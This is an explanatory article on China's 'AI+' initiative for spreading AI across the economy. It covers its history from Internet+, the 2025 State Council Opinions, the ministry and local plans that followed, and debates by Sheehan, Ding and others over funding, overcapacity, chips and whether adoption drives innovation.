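# China's "AI+" initiative: the policy of spreading AI through every economic sector

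## What "AI+" means and where it came from

"AI+" (人工智能+, "AI Plus" in official English) is the Chinese government's programme for using artificial intelligence in every industry, public services and government. Premier Li Qiang announced it in March 2024. The State Council, China's cabinet, set it out in full in August 2025 in Document No. 11, the 2025 Opinions. "Opinions" (意见) are a type of policy directive.

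Officials form policy headings such as "AI+ manufacturing" or "AI+ health" by adding the name of a field to a technology. An asphalt plant in Shandong province, owned by Shandong Chambroad Petrochemicals, shows what such a heading can mean in practice. Workers there used to inspect equipment by listening, touching and smelling, and operators had to watch and adjust the settings for long stretches whenever the raw material changed. The company then brought in TPT, a large AI model for time series (readings taken in sequence over time), which now tunes the production settings, predicts changes in key indicators and adjusts operations when something goes wrong. According to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026), manual operations in the control room became more than 80 percent less frequent and the on-site workload fell by more than a third. The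 article is a Party newspaper's showcase and gives no figures for cost or output, so it is more useful as an example of "AI+" than as proof of the gains.

AI+ also covers uses of AI outside industry. People's Daily Online's examples of AI+ include the asphalt plant, a neighbourhood office in Chongqing where an AI assistant takes residents' requests around the clock, and a Chinese weather-warning system that more than 50 countries use through the cloud.

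### Terms

AI+ is a policy for diffusion, the economists' term for the spread of a technology from its inventors to ordinary users and firms. Diffusion is a separate achievement from invention. A country's laboratories may build the best AI models in the world while most of its factories run as before.

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general models at a given time. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Much of the foreign debate about AI+ is about how much Chinese leaders care about frontier AI and AGI compared with diffusion.

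Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Suppose an economy's output grows by 5 percent in a year, while its labour grows by 1 percent and its capital by 6 percent. Suppose also that wages make up 60 percent of national income and returns to capital the other 40 percent. Economists use these shares as weights.

- Growth from added labour and capital: (0.6 × 1%) + (0.4 × 6%) = 3%
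- Growth in total factor productivity: 5% − 3% = 2%

Because the figure is a remainder, it includes measurement errors along with real gains in efficiency. Still, it distinguishes between outcomes that look alike in a list of AI projects. Total factor productivity rises when a steelworks gets more good steel from the same furnaces and staff, but falls when a city builds a data centre that nobody rents, because capital has grown and output has not.

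"New quality productive forces" (新质生产力) is Xi Jinping's term for growth that comes from technology and efficiency instead of more labour and investment. "Productive forces" is a Marxist term for the workers, tools and materials with which a society produces. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council named a large rise in total factor productivity, a measure of economic efficiency, as the "core hallmark" (核心标志) of these forces in *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见*, which Xinhua published in 2026. By the government's own standard, AI+ therefore has to make the economy more efficient, and counting installed systems would not show whether it has.

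### Internet+ and the contrast with AI+

The name "AI+" follows "Internet+", a programme the government launched in 2015 to link traditional industries to internet platforms. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*, a commentary with a translation of the 2025 Opinions, gives two examples. Internet plus restaurants produced the delivery platforms Meituan and Ele.me, and internet plus taxis produced the ride-hailing company Didi. The 2015 policy paper already included AI as its eleventh sub-item.

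The closest thing to an official account of how AI+ differs from Internet+ appeared in the *People's Daily* on 27 August 2025, the day after the government published the 2025 Opinions. It was written by Zhang Yaqin, a professor at Tsinghua University, and Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that coordinates AI+. Zhang and Huo (2025) describe both the internet and AI as general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use. They say Internet+ was about "connection", meaning that networks carried information and firms used it to rearrange their processes and work more efficiently. AI+ adds "cognitive capabilities", so the technology also applies and creates knowledge.

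People often shorten this contrast by saying that the internet "connects" and AI "empowers" (赋能). Zhang and Huo do not use "empowers" in their version, but Geopolitechs does, attributing it to "some experts". The State Council also uses the word in its 2025 Opinions, which set a 2030 goal of AI empowering "high-quality development" across the board.

The contrast holds reasonably well for products. As Geopolitechs points out, a meal ordered through an app is the same meal, and a taxi hailed through Didi is the same car. The model at the asphalt plant, however, changes how the plant makes asphalt. The contrast is less clear for processes, because Zhang and Huo themselves credit Internet+ with re-engineering production.

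Geopolitechs likens the pace of AI adoption that the State Council wants by 2027 to the spread of the payment apps WeChat Pay and Alipay between 2015 and 2018. The comparison seems fair for an AI assistant on a phone, but it is weaker for a factory, where a model has to fit particular machines and materials and much of the work may need to be redone for each new plant.

### Local use before central adoption

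For about eight years between Internet+ and the 2024 announcement, officials, journalists and companies applied the phrase "AI+" to many different things. *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* (Hope, 2025) traces this history and presents it as a good example of how Chinese policy is made, with local experiments first and national adoption later.

Hope starts with the "Internet+" AI three-year action plan, which the NDRC published in May 2016. The plus sign in that title follows "Internet", not "AI", so the plan is better read as a precursor to AI+ than as its first use. The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan followed in July 2017. It does not contain the phrase "AI+" either, but it lays out "application scenarios" for AI in healthcare, finance, manufacturing, education and security. In Chinese policy language, an application scenario is a concrete setting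 where people use AI, such as inspecting steel on a production line. Within two weeks, a Beijing newspaper wrote about "AI+ education" and predicted a wave of investment.

The label then spread quickly and was used rather loosely. In 2018 newspapers applied it to easier travel and traffic lights. In March 2019 the state broadcaster CGTN defined the term for English-speaking audiences as the deep integration of "AI technology and Internet platforms" with old and new industries, which suggests that the clear distinction between Internet+ and AI+ came later.

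Local governments took up the phrase at about this time. In May 2019 Shanghai launched a pilot zone for AI innovation and application, with four headings: AI plus research and development, manufacturing, daily life, and transport. In its annual work report of January 2020, the Beijing city government said it wanted to cultivate "AI+ health" as an emerging industry and build an "AI+ government affairs" platform. Security companies also sold "AI+ security" products as a way to strengthen "social governance", a term that, as Hope notes, in practice generally means pervasive surveillance when technology is involved. In 2023 Beijing reversed the formula and proposed training people in "X+AI", meaning specialists who add AI to their own field as a tool.

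Shanghai and Beijing were using "AI+" as a policy heading four or five years before the premier did, so the label fits the pattern of local trial before central adoption quite well. The underlying policy fits it less well, because central planners had already called for AI across industry in 2016 and 2017. Local officials seem to have contributed the wording and the early projects more than the direction. Hope also reports no results from the Shanghai zone or the Beijing platform. National leaders may have adopted AI+ because the trials had worked, or because the phrase was by then in common use and Internet+ offered a ready model, and the dates are consistent with both explanations.

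In February 2025 a Zhejiang University professor called AI+ "a new paradigm" in the magazine *People's Tribune*, but warned in the same article that existing "AI+X" and "X+AI" efforts "remain superficial".

### The national texts, 2024 to 2026

The phrase entered national policy on 5 March 2024 in the Government Work Report, the premier's annual address to the legislature on the government's record and plans. Among measures for the digital economy, Premier Li Qiang promised to "launch an AI Plus initiative", according to the official English text in Xinhua's *Report on the Work of the Government (II)* (2024). The report included no definition, target or budget for the initiative, but Xinhua still announced it that morning in a separate one-sentence bulletin, *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024). AI+ was linked to efficiency from the start, because the promise came under the first of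 the year's major tasks, which was to develop new quality productive forces and, among other things, raise total factor productivity.

In the Work Report of March 2025, Li said that through the initiative the government would support wide use of large AI models and combine digital technology with China's strength in manufacturing and its large market. He also named products, including smart vehicles, robots and manufacturing equipment.

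The government then turned to international policy, releasing a Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, as the World AI Conference (WAIC) opened in Shanghai. The State Council alluded to this plan a month later in the 2025 Opinions, as Hope observes, and made global cooperation one of the six fields of AI+.

The State Council dated the 2025 Opinions 21 August and published them on 26 August. Their full title is *国务院关于深入实施"人工智能+"行动的意见*, roughly "Opinions of the State Council on deeply implementing the 'AI+' initiative". After two years of covering the initiative in single paragraphs, the government now gave it a whole document, with six fields of action and goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The stated purpose had also grown to include the "broad and deep integration" of AI with all industries and fields, and through it a new form of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" (智能经济和智能社会).

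That phrase returned in March 2026, when Li promised, in the English text of the *Report on the Work of the Government* (2026), to "create new forms of smart economy" and to "advance and expand the AI Plus Initiative". Other translators render the same Chinese term, 智能经济, as "intelligent economy", which has caused some confusion. The idea was new to Work Reports, but the State Council had used it the previous August in the 2025 Opinions, although People's Daily Online presents it as new in 2026. China Daily (2026) noted that this was the third Work Report in a row to feature AI+.

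Some of the content was new in 2026. An expert told China Daily that the smart economy consists of AI in traditional industries, which is AI+ in the older sense, and "AI-native" business, meaning companies and products that could not exist without AI. That year's Work Report was also the first to mention AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Li paired them with "intelligent terminals", the official name for devices that carry AI, such as phones, cars and robots.

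On the same day as the 2026 Work Report, the government submitted its draft of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030). The legislature approved the plan on 12 March, and Xinhua released the full text a day later. Hope had suggested in September 2025 that this might become the first five-year plan with AI+ as a major policy, and it did. A chapter on digital and intelligent technology opens with the instruction to "fully implement" (全面实施) the initiative and to combine AI with science, industry, culture, public welfare and social governance. The plan covers AGI more briefly. The draft included a commitment to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", as translated in Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), and the approved version kept the clause in a section on models and algorithms.

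The most senior endorsement came on 9 October 2026 with the opinions on new quality productive forces. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued these jointly, whereas the 2025 Opinions came from the State Council alone. AI+ is the tenth of nineteen measures, in the part on joining scientific to industrial innovation. The item begins with using AI to transform old industries, then turns to smart vehicles, phones, computers and humanoid robots, and only then to basic theory, core technology and the supply of computing power. Liu Zhenzhong, who heads a research office on new quality productive forces at an NDRC institute, said that developing these forces means using intelligent technology to give traditional industries new life, not abandoning them. His comments appeared in a state media report that Wallstreetcn reprinted as *中共中央、国务院：部署19项重点举措，全面实施"人工智能+"行动*. On 16 October,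 the State Council heard a progress report on AI+, as Zhang (2026) reported in *再提"人工智能+"！国务院最新部署*.

Unlike the short early texts, the October opinions also warn local governments not to chase size and completeness, let money drift from the real economy into speculation, or create bubbles (搞泡沫化). Officials who cause major losses by rushing in and investing blindly will have to answer for them. The data centre that nobody rents, from the earlier example, is the kind of project this warning covers. The warning suggests that by late 2026 the leaders were worried about local governments taking up the slogan too eagerly and for the wrong projects.

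## What the 2025 Opinions order and how they are carried out

The only numerical targets in the 2025 Opinions are for the penetration rate of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 (State Council, 2025). A penetration rate is the share of a group that uses a technology, but the State Council does not specify the group. The other, looser goals are for the "intelligent economy" to be a major source of growth by 2030 and for China to have entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society by 2035.

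The instructions fall under six fields, each with several paragraphs of tasks. The table gives one task from each field.

| Field | One instruction |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Build large models for science, and open datasets that researchers can share |
| Industry | Use AI in design, pilot testing, production, service and operations |
| Consumption | Develop connected cars, AI phones, robots, smart home devices and wearables |
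| Public welfare | Bring "smart learning partners" and virtual teachers into education |
| Governance | Use AI for public security warnings and public security management |
| Global cooperation | Help countries of the Global South build up their own AI capabilities |

The programme covers policing, as part of its governance field, along with crop breeding and home appliances. The governance goals also include AI that identifies information online and handles risks in real time, and in China the control of online information includes censorship.

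Eight further items cover what all six fields need. For models, the State Council wants more efficient training and better capability tests. For data, it wants publicly funded projects to release copyrighted material lawfully, and it encourages ways of paying data suppliers. The item on computing power covers Chinese AI chips and a national network of data centres. To support applications, the government will build pilot bases, where developers test AI for one industry, and will tolerate some failed trials. Universities should count open-source contributions towards course credit, and companies should use shares and stock options to keep talented staff. The last two items cover law and finance, and security problems such as hallucinations and biased algorithms.

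The finance item promises more fiscal support, "patient capital" and help from government procurement, but the document contains no budget. Local governments are to adapt the programme to their own conditions, with the NDRC coordinating. The document does not mention AGI.

### Call-and-response

Matt Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, explains how such a text can produce action without a budget. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, calls the process "call-and-response". The leadership declares a technology a priority, and ministries then write plans for their own sectors. Local officials look for projects because they expect better evaluations and faster promotion for advancing the priority. Companies and investors follow, hoping for subsidies and a growing market.

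After the national AI plan of 2017, for example, the police in a Beijing district spent 2.75 million yuan on person-tracking software, and a development zone in Nanjing announced an AI venture fund of 8 billion yuan. Sheehan accepts that many such projects are wasteful, but thinks a campaign can still be worthwhile overall if the technology is useful in enough places. He believes both Internet+ and the 2017 plan sped up the growth of their industries. He bases this mostly on what he saw and heard in China at the time, and admits that nobody can fully separate the effect of a policy from growth already under way.

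### From the State Council to the steelworks

The response in manufacturing came four months after the Opinions. MIIT, the industry ministry, and seven other government bodies drew up a plan dated 25 December 2025 and published it on 7 January 2026. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) has far more numbers than the State Council's text. Its targets for 2027 include:

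- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing
- 1,000 industrial agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical application scenarios in wide use
- 1,000 benchmark companies for others to copy

An appendix covers each of the main industries. For steel, MIIT asks for public datasets, models that cover the whole production process, and agents that trace defects, predict product quality and adjust schedules in real time. MIIT offers little new money. It tells officials to plan the use of "existing funding channels" and encourages local governments to give companies "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which lower the cost of developing and using AI.

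The ministry also asks for national pilot bases in key manufacturing sectors. The metallurgy base opened in Nanjing on 15 June 2026. It will build datasets, models for the industry, software tools and testing platforms, according to Reuters' *China launches national AI pilot base for steel industry* (2026).

Six bases in Zhejiang province illustrate the daily work. Zhejiang Daily's *走出实验室，AI如何落地千行百业* (2026) describes a robotics start-up there whose prototype always grasped objects correctly in the laboratory but often missed on a real production line. The robotics base in Hangzhou therefore trains robots to carry, grasp and assemble objects in more varied settings. The medical base is recruiting nearly 300 senior hospital specialists from 64 clinical fields to design tests for diagnostic models. Engineers at the petrochemical base in Ningbo try out models in working plants, and a person still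 makes the final adjustment. The tourism base breaks common functions such as guides and customer service into modules, because most of the province's roughly 300,000 small cultural and tourism organisations could not develop AI themselves.

The factory example is a steel mill that used to rely on experienced workers, who watched the flame and listened to the furnace, to decide where to cut billets (semi-finished steel bars). Engineers trained an AI system on five years of production records and 2,000 pieces of expert knowledge, and it now cuts billets with an error of no more than 0.2 percent, according to CCTV.com's *我国加速推进"人工智能+制造"专项行动* (2026). The article attributes an economic benefit of more than 200 million yuan to lower ironmaking costs and fuel use. It does not explain how cutting billets better would reduce the cost of ironmaking, an earlier stage of production, so other changes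 at the mill may account for part of the saving. It also does not name the mill or connect it with the Nanjing base. The chain from the State Council to the pilot base is therefore well documented, but the link from the base to the factory is an assumption.

By late November 2026 China had more than 30 national pilot bases. In *抓好AI应用中试基地建设*, an article in the state-run *Economic Daily*, Xu and Pan (2026) find that some bases already duplicate each other's functions and lack clear ways of making money. They attribute both problems to weak links with industry and its needs, and advise regions with little industry to use a neighbour's base instead of building a full set of facilities.

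Progress on the other targets is hard to judge. MIIT wants 500 scenarios in wide use by 2027. On 15 October 2026 it published a list of more than 1,000 "high-value scenarios" in 20 industries, but the list is a guide for companies deciding where to use AI, not a count of scenarios in wide use. Yicai's *深化拓展"人工智能+"，国常会最新部署* (2026) cites unsourced statistics showing that nearly half of AI+ scenarios have stayed at the pilot stage. The government wants 1,000 industrial agents by 2027 and has selected just over 100 for promotion, although the two counts may use different standards.

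### Local and sectoral answers

Local governments can act ahead of central policy as well as respond to it, and Shanghai has done both. On 11 August 2025, ten days before the date on the Opinions, the city adopted a plan to bring AI to 3,000 manufacturers within three years, which its economic commission set out in *上海市加快推动"AI+制造"发展的实施方案* (2025). In July 2026 the commission responded to MIIT's plan with funding. *上海市进一步推动"AI+制造"发展的若干措施* (2026) offers up to 20 million yuan for a manufacturing pilot base and up to 40 million yuan towards a company's cost of renting computing power.

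Chongqing's economic commission (2025) issued a plan on 30 December 2025 that cites the Opinions directly. Its first two targets for 2027 are for 90 percent of larger industrial firms to use digital design tools and for 75 percent of key production processes to run under numerical control. A factory could meet both through ordinary digitalisation, without using any AI, which suggests that part of the local response consists of older programmes under a new name.

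Other ministries have written plans of their own:

- **Energy:** By 2027 the government wants at least five specialised large models in deep use in industries such as power grids, coal, and oil and gas, along with ten demonstration projects, according to the NDRC and National Energy Administration's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025).
- **Education:** The goal for 2030 is AI education at every stage of schooling. In its introduction to the *"AI + Education" Action Plan*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the plan also covers more effective classroom surveillance of teachers and students.
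- **Software:** MIIT wants AI coding tools and development platforms to reach 20,000 larger software companies by 2028, as Yicai reported in September 2026.

### The investor-state

Local governments also buy shares in companies. Harvard researchers Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire call a state that does this an "investor-state" in an April 2026 working paper, summarised in the HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*. Such a state regulates and subsidises companies but also owns shares in them, mostly through more than 2,000 "government guidance funds", which put public money into industries the government favours and try to attract private money alongside it.

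Chen and Rithmire's main case is UBTECH, a humanoid robot maker based in Shenzhen. The city government of Liuzhou, a car-making centre in southern China, invested 200 million yuan in the company to bring its robots into local automotive supply chains. UBTECH also had land grants, nearby suppliers and industrial customers. Its Liuzhou plant reportedly made its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its 1,000th in December. The Walker S2 can change its own batteries, so in principle it can work around the clock (Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi, 2025).

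The case shows how quickly a city can help a company scale up production. It is weaker evidence of diffusion, because the number of robots built does not show how many do useful work in factories. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen says that robot hands still lack human dexterity and that models trained on text are poorly suited to judging distances and moving objects on a production line. He thinks UBTECH has made some progress but needs "much more improvement".

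UBTECH has filed 4,091 patents and has spent an average of 62.4 percent of its revenue on research and development. The HBS AI Institute treats this spending as a sign of commitment to innovation. It also leaves little more than a third of revenue for making and selling the robots, so the company probably depends heavily on investors. The first Walker S2 left the Liuzhou plant two months before the State Council published the Opinions, so the case is a better illustration of the wider system on which AI+ relies than of the effect of the Opinions.

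### Sheehan's case against the plan

Sheehan doubts that call-and-response will work as well for AI+ as it did for Internet+. He argues that it worked before because governments and private investors had plenty of money and investors trusted the government's signals.

Local governments have less to spend because their income from land sales, once large, has fallen with the property market. Sheehan cites figures from the research firm Rhodium Group showing a drop in fiscal revenue from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025. Some local governments no longer pay staff and contractors on time and have little money left for AI projects.

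Private funding has fallen too. ITJuzi, a Chinese investment database, recorded 974 investments in Chinese AI companies in 2021, worth about $25 billion. In 2024 it recorded 510, worth $8.6 billion. By early September 2025 it had recorded another 507, worth only $5.7 billion, while AI companies outside China had raised around $100 billion that year. Sheehan thinks many Chinese investors also lost trust in the government during its campaign against technology companies.

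His third argument is that companies need more technical skill to adopt AI than they did under Internet+. A restaurant could join a delivery platform and take orders with little trouble, but a company that wants to put AI into a production process needs either its own skilled engineers or a specialised start-up. Start-ups lack funding, and the state-owned companies that the Party can mobilise most easily are not known for technical talent.

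Sheehan then gives the best counterarguments. The shortage of cash is milder in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, and these richer places could work out the problems before private companies spread the results. Private investment may recover now that the government's support is clear. China's robot makers are also close to factories, which should speed up testing. Even without money, the plan can help by giving officials some political cover if they try something with AI and it fails. Its language on data may also encourage courts to give AI companies more freedom to train on copyrighted work.

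He still leans towards the case against. He thinks such documents have most of their effect within about two years, and the finances of 2025 were poor. If China does spread AI quickly over the next five to ten years, he expects the reasons to be an economic recovery, cheaper integration and persistent entrepreneurs.

### What has happened to the money since

Sheehan's figures probably understated AI funding, at least in robotics. Leia Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that Chinese start-ups in "embodied intelligence", mainly robots, raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in the first nine months of 2025. That is more than ITJuzi's total for all Chinese AI companies up to early September. The extra month is unlikely to explain the gap, so the two counts are probably based on different definitions of an AI company.

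The state is also investing in AI. In January 2025 MIIT and the finance ministry set up a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) fund for AI companies, from suppliers of computing power to makers of applications. The fund is almost as large as ITJuzi's figure for all AI investment in 2024, although it will pay out over many years. Less than a year later the NDRC and the finance ministry launched a 100 billion yuan fund, which they hope will attract a trillion yuan from regional and private investors. This fund also covers chips, quantum technology and biopharmaceuticals, so only part of it will go to AI.

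Private money does not seem to have recovered in the same way. State capital made up 82 percent of new contributions to Chinese venture funds in 2024, and Wang, writing in August 2026, describes it as still pouring in. She gives no 2026 total for AI venture funding to extend Sheehan's series. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) points out that text models and general assistants earn little in China, which gives private investors a clear reason to hold back. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI developer, is now partly state-owned.

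State money has therefore weakened Sheehan's argument about funding, but it may be poorly suited to slow work in factories. Wang writes that national funds, which invest over 15 to 20 years, pass their money through regional funds to private managers. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals also include a clause that forces the company to buy back the investor's shares if it misses a target, such as going public by a set date. By the time the money reaches a start-up, the investor often wants a return within three to five years. MERICS, a German research institute on China, also finds that chips receive the most state support, while models and applications get less direct help.

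Shanghai's grants fit Sheehan's reply that rich cities would lead, but there is less sign yet of AI spreading from them to the rest of the country. According to Chen, eight developed cities hold the great majority of China's AI companies and capital. The Opinions give some support to the idea of policy as permission, since the State Council asks in them for systems that tolerate trial and error. The October 2026 opinions on new quality productive forces narrow that permission, since officials now risk punishment for large losses from blind investment.

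Sheehan's argument that integration is difficult has held up best. This difficulty would help explain why nearly half of the scenarios remain pilots, and more funding does not remove it. That share does not prove failure, because Yicai reported it only 14 months after the Opinions came out and many industrial projects take longer than that.

### Overcapacity

If call-and-response works, too many local governments may respond in the same way. Scott Singer warns in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that they will waste a great deal unless they coordinate. The result would be "involution" (内卷), the Chinese term for companies with similar products competing ever harder for shrinking returns.

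Parts of the AI industry already have duplicate products and excess capacity. Wang recounts that by mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical. Developers proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024. Many data centres have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and investors have scrapped more than 100 projects. More than 150 companies now make humanoid robots. Chen thinks that if engineers solve the technical problems, robotics could repeat the history of solar panels and electric cars, with falling prices, too many factories and a surge of exports.

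The central government has tried to prevent this. Under MIIT's manufacturing plan, officials are to guide companies away from "rat race" competition, and the NDRC has tightened approval for new data centres. Wang reports that many observers doubt the state will go much further, because excess capacity also serves its goals. The price war among model developers cut the cost of using their models through an interface by more than 90 percent, which makes AI affordable for many more companies. She cites electric cars as a precedent. About 500 ventures started between 2015 and 2019 and roughly 400 later closed, but the survivors' cars became cheap enough to compete around the world.

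The comparison works better for the companies that make AI than for those that need to use it. An electric car is useful as soon as someone buys it, but a factory that buys a cheap robot or model still has to fit it into its production line, which a price war does little to make easier.

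## The argument for application first, and the dispute over the frontier

Four claims make up the case for putting application first. Officials and analysts usually make them separately, but they fit together as one argument:

1. China's workforce is shrinking, so growth has to come from productivity.
2. AI raises a country's productivity only if people use it widely.
3. China is better placed to use AI than to lead at the frontier, because it has a full range of industries but too few advanced chips.
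4. Using AI leads to new inventions, so a country that starts with applications does not give up on innovation.

Much depends on the claim about invention. Without it, China would be accepting second place in the technology itself.

### A smaller workforce

Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative*, a briefing from a consultancy that covers Chinese policy, makes the demographic case. China's population peaked at about 1.41 billion in 2021, and forecasters expect it to fall by 100 to 200 million by 2050. About 22 percent of Chinese people were over 60 in 2025, and the share is likely to reach 32.5 percent by 2035. The fertility rate was about 1.0 children per woman in 2024, less than half the 2.1 needed to keep the population stable.

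The leadership nevertheless wants the economy to grow by an average of at least 4.5 percent a year until 2035. Productivity growth has been weak. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, reports that total factor productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year in the decade before the global financial crisis but by only 0.7 percent a year from 2009 to 2018. Ding also cites an estimate that total factor productivity shrank by 0.5 percent a year between 2010 and 2017.

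A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the workforce shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, and wages make up 60 percent of national income, as in the earlier example. If productivity grows by 2.8 percent a year, China can reach 4.5 percent growth by adding 5 percent to its capital each year. If productivity grows by only 0.7 percent, it has to add more than 10 percent. That would make China rely even more on investment-led growth, which "new quality productive forces" are supposed to replace.

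This shows that China needs productivity growth, but not that the growth has to come from AI. Trivium China lists better management, education, a better legal system and more open markets as other sources. Ding blames part of the slowdown on inefficient spending on infrastructure, which the government could reduce without new technology. A more immediate problem is that Chinese households spend less than the country's leaders would like. A factory that makes more goods with fewer workers adds little to growth if nobody buys the goods.

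### Why AI has to spread

The claim that wide use matters more than invention comes from economic history. Ding calls AI a general-purpose technology, which economists define as one that keeps improving, has uses in many industries and depends on further inventions in each of them. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, he gives electricity as the standard example. Factories had run on a central steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Electricity made factories much more productive only after owners rearranged them so that each machine had its own power source.

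Ding argues that countries rose to economic leadership by spreading such technologies, even when others had invented more. Between 1870 and 1914 Germany led in advanced chemicals, but American companies spread the use of interchangeable parts to sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. The United States grew faster than both Germany and Britain.

The same history casts doubt on the AI+ timetable. Ding told ChinaTalk that revolutionary technologies have often taken four or five decades to spread through society, while the State Council's last goal is set for 2035. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, suggests that AI could spread faster, because investors already expect large gains and a venture capital industry exists to fund its spread. Trivium China points out that nobody knows how widely a country must use AI before the gains appear, or how large those gains must be to make up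 for a falling population.

The history may also be a poor guide to AGI. Engineers had to adapt electricity to each factory, but AGI could do some of the adapting itself. The first country to build it might then gain a great deal before most of its companies had learned to use AI. The argument for application first is therefore more convincing if one expects AGI to be far off, or to spread as slowly as electricity did.

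### Strong in industry, short of chips

At a meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang on 16 October 2026, the State Council listed China's advantages as a "comprehensive industrial system, diverse application scenarios and strong engineering capabilities", according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026).

China's disadvantage is computing power. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, compares the largest models of 2025. The American company xAI trained Grok 4 with about 33 times as much computation as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion of capital in AI that year, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion, although another estimate puts the Chinese figure at $98 billion.

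US export controls account for part of the gap. Practitioners at the World AI Conference in July 2026 told Asia Society contributors that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Chinese developers still trained their most advanced models largely on Nvidia-class hardware accessed through partners abroad. They also lost engineering time adapting models to Chinese chips.

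The controls have slowed Chinese developers without shutting them out. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model as the conference opened, and Samm Sacks of the think tank New America writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that it "sparked a firestorm among U.S. policymakers". Huawei now tries to make up for weaker chips by linking as many as 8,192 of them into one system. Asia Society judges this a costly but workable way to train models, but less effective at making them cheap to run. A country that puts AI everywhere has to run its models constantly, so the chip shortage is a problem for AI+ as well as for frontier development.

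### Ding's "diffusion deficit"

Having many factories does not guarantee that ordinary companies will use AI in them. Ding says China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through the economy.

Ding bases this mainly on how slowly Chinese companies took up earlier digital technology. China ranked 83rd in the International Telecommunication Union's index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States. In 2018 the cloud adoption rate of American companies averaged more than 85 percent, over twice the Chinese rate. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized companies had begun to use data-based prediction. Ding accepts that mobile payments and high-speed rail spread very quickly, but thinks they were exceptions.

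His explanation starts with ordinary engineers, whom companies need to adapt general models to their own data and machines. This work does not require leading researchers. China has fewer than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and many of its universities lack the computing power and data to give students practice. Links between universities and industry are also weaker than in the United States. From 2015 to 2019, American university and company researchers wrote more than twice as many AI papers together as their Chinese counterparts.

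The other part of the explanation is who decides to adopt new technology. Ding told ChinaTalk that small and medium-sized firms drive most productivity growth. In remarks quoted by Trivium China, he adds that market forces must lead adoption in these firms for it to be fast and efficient, which puts central planning at a disadvantage. As a warning, he cites the Soviet Union, which had excellent scientists and launched Sputnik but could not spread computers through a planned economy. Japan had a market economy but still fell behind the United States in using computers, which Ding attributes to a rigid university system that trained too few software engineers.

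State-owned companies have struggled to digitize too. Trivium China cites a 2022 survey in which only 4.5 percent of their executives said their digital projects were meeting expectations. Sixty percent said their companies were still at an early stage, with changes limited to a single unit or process. The government wants these heavy-industry companies to lead the adoption of AI.

Most of Ding's dated evidence is from 2013 to 2020, before large language models were in common use, and some of the obstacles he describes have become smaller. He worried that draft rules from April 2023 would keep Chinese models from the public. The internet regulator did hold back their wide release for most of that year, as Sheehan recounts, but in 2024 it began to move from something close to licensing towards simpler registration. In advice meant for the United States, Ding has also suggested that governments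 could subsidise small companies to learn from leading ones, for example through vouchers. MIIT's compute and model vouchers are a similar idea, but training millions of engineers will take much longer.

Sheehan disagrees with Ding about China's past record. He thinks that over about 20 years China has done "a pretty amazing job" of using the spread of technology to move into more valuable industries, from better manufacturing to Internet+ and early uses of AI. He blames today's difficulties on a weak economy and tight local budgets, not on a lasting weakness in how China adopts technology. He also suspects that China's technology boom from 2010 to 2020 was as much a result of its economic boom as a cause.

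The two views are easier to reconcile than they look, because consumers and the companies that serve them adopted new technology very quickly while many industrial companies lagged. Ding's argument is more relevant to AI+, since the productivity gains are supposed to come largely from industrial companies. But his argument is based on other technologies, and only figures on how industrial companies use AI can show whether it applies here.

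### Whether use leads to invention

The October meeting called for China to "drive technological innovation through practical applications", in Xinhua's translation. It also called for work on algorithms, more computing power and electricity, and better data, so the State Council was not relying on applications alone to produce new technology.

Luong describes in most detail how use could lead to invention. She finds two feedback loops, one in software and one in factories.

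The software loop depends on open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers learned in training). Other developers download a model, adapt it and publish their own versions. Their work shows what is useful and gives the next developer a better starting point, which attracts more users. By the end of 2025, developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. DeepSeek says a smaller reasoning model it built using Qwen can outperform OpenAI's o1-mini.

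The factory loop depends on data. A factory installs an AI system, the system records what happens on the production line, and engineers use the records to improve the model. The better model can then take on harder work, which produces more records. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where images from high-definition cameras helped AI improve quality inspection. Equipment repair rates fell by 20 percent, and the factory saved more than 1 million yuan a year.

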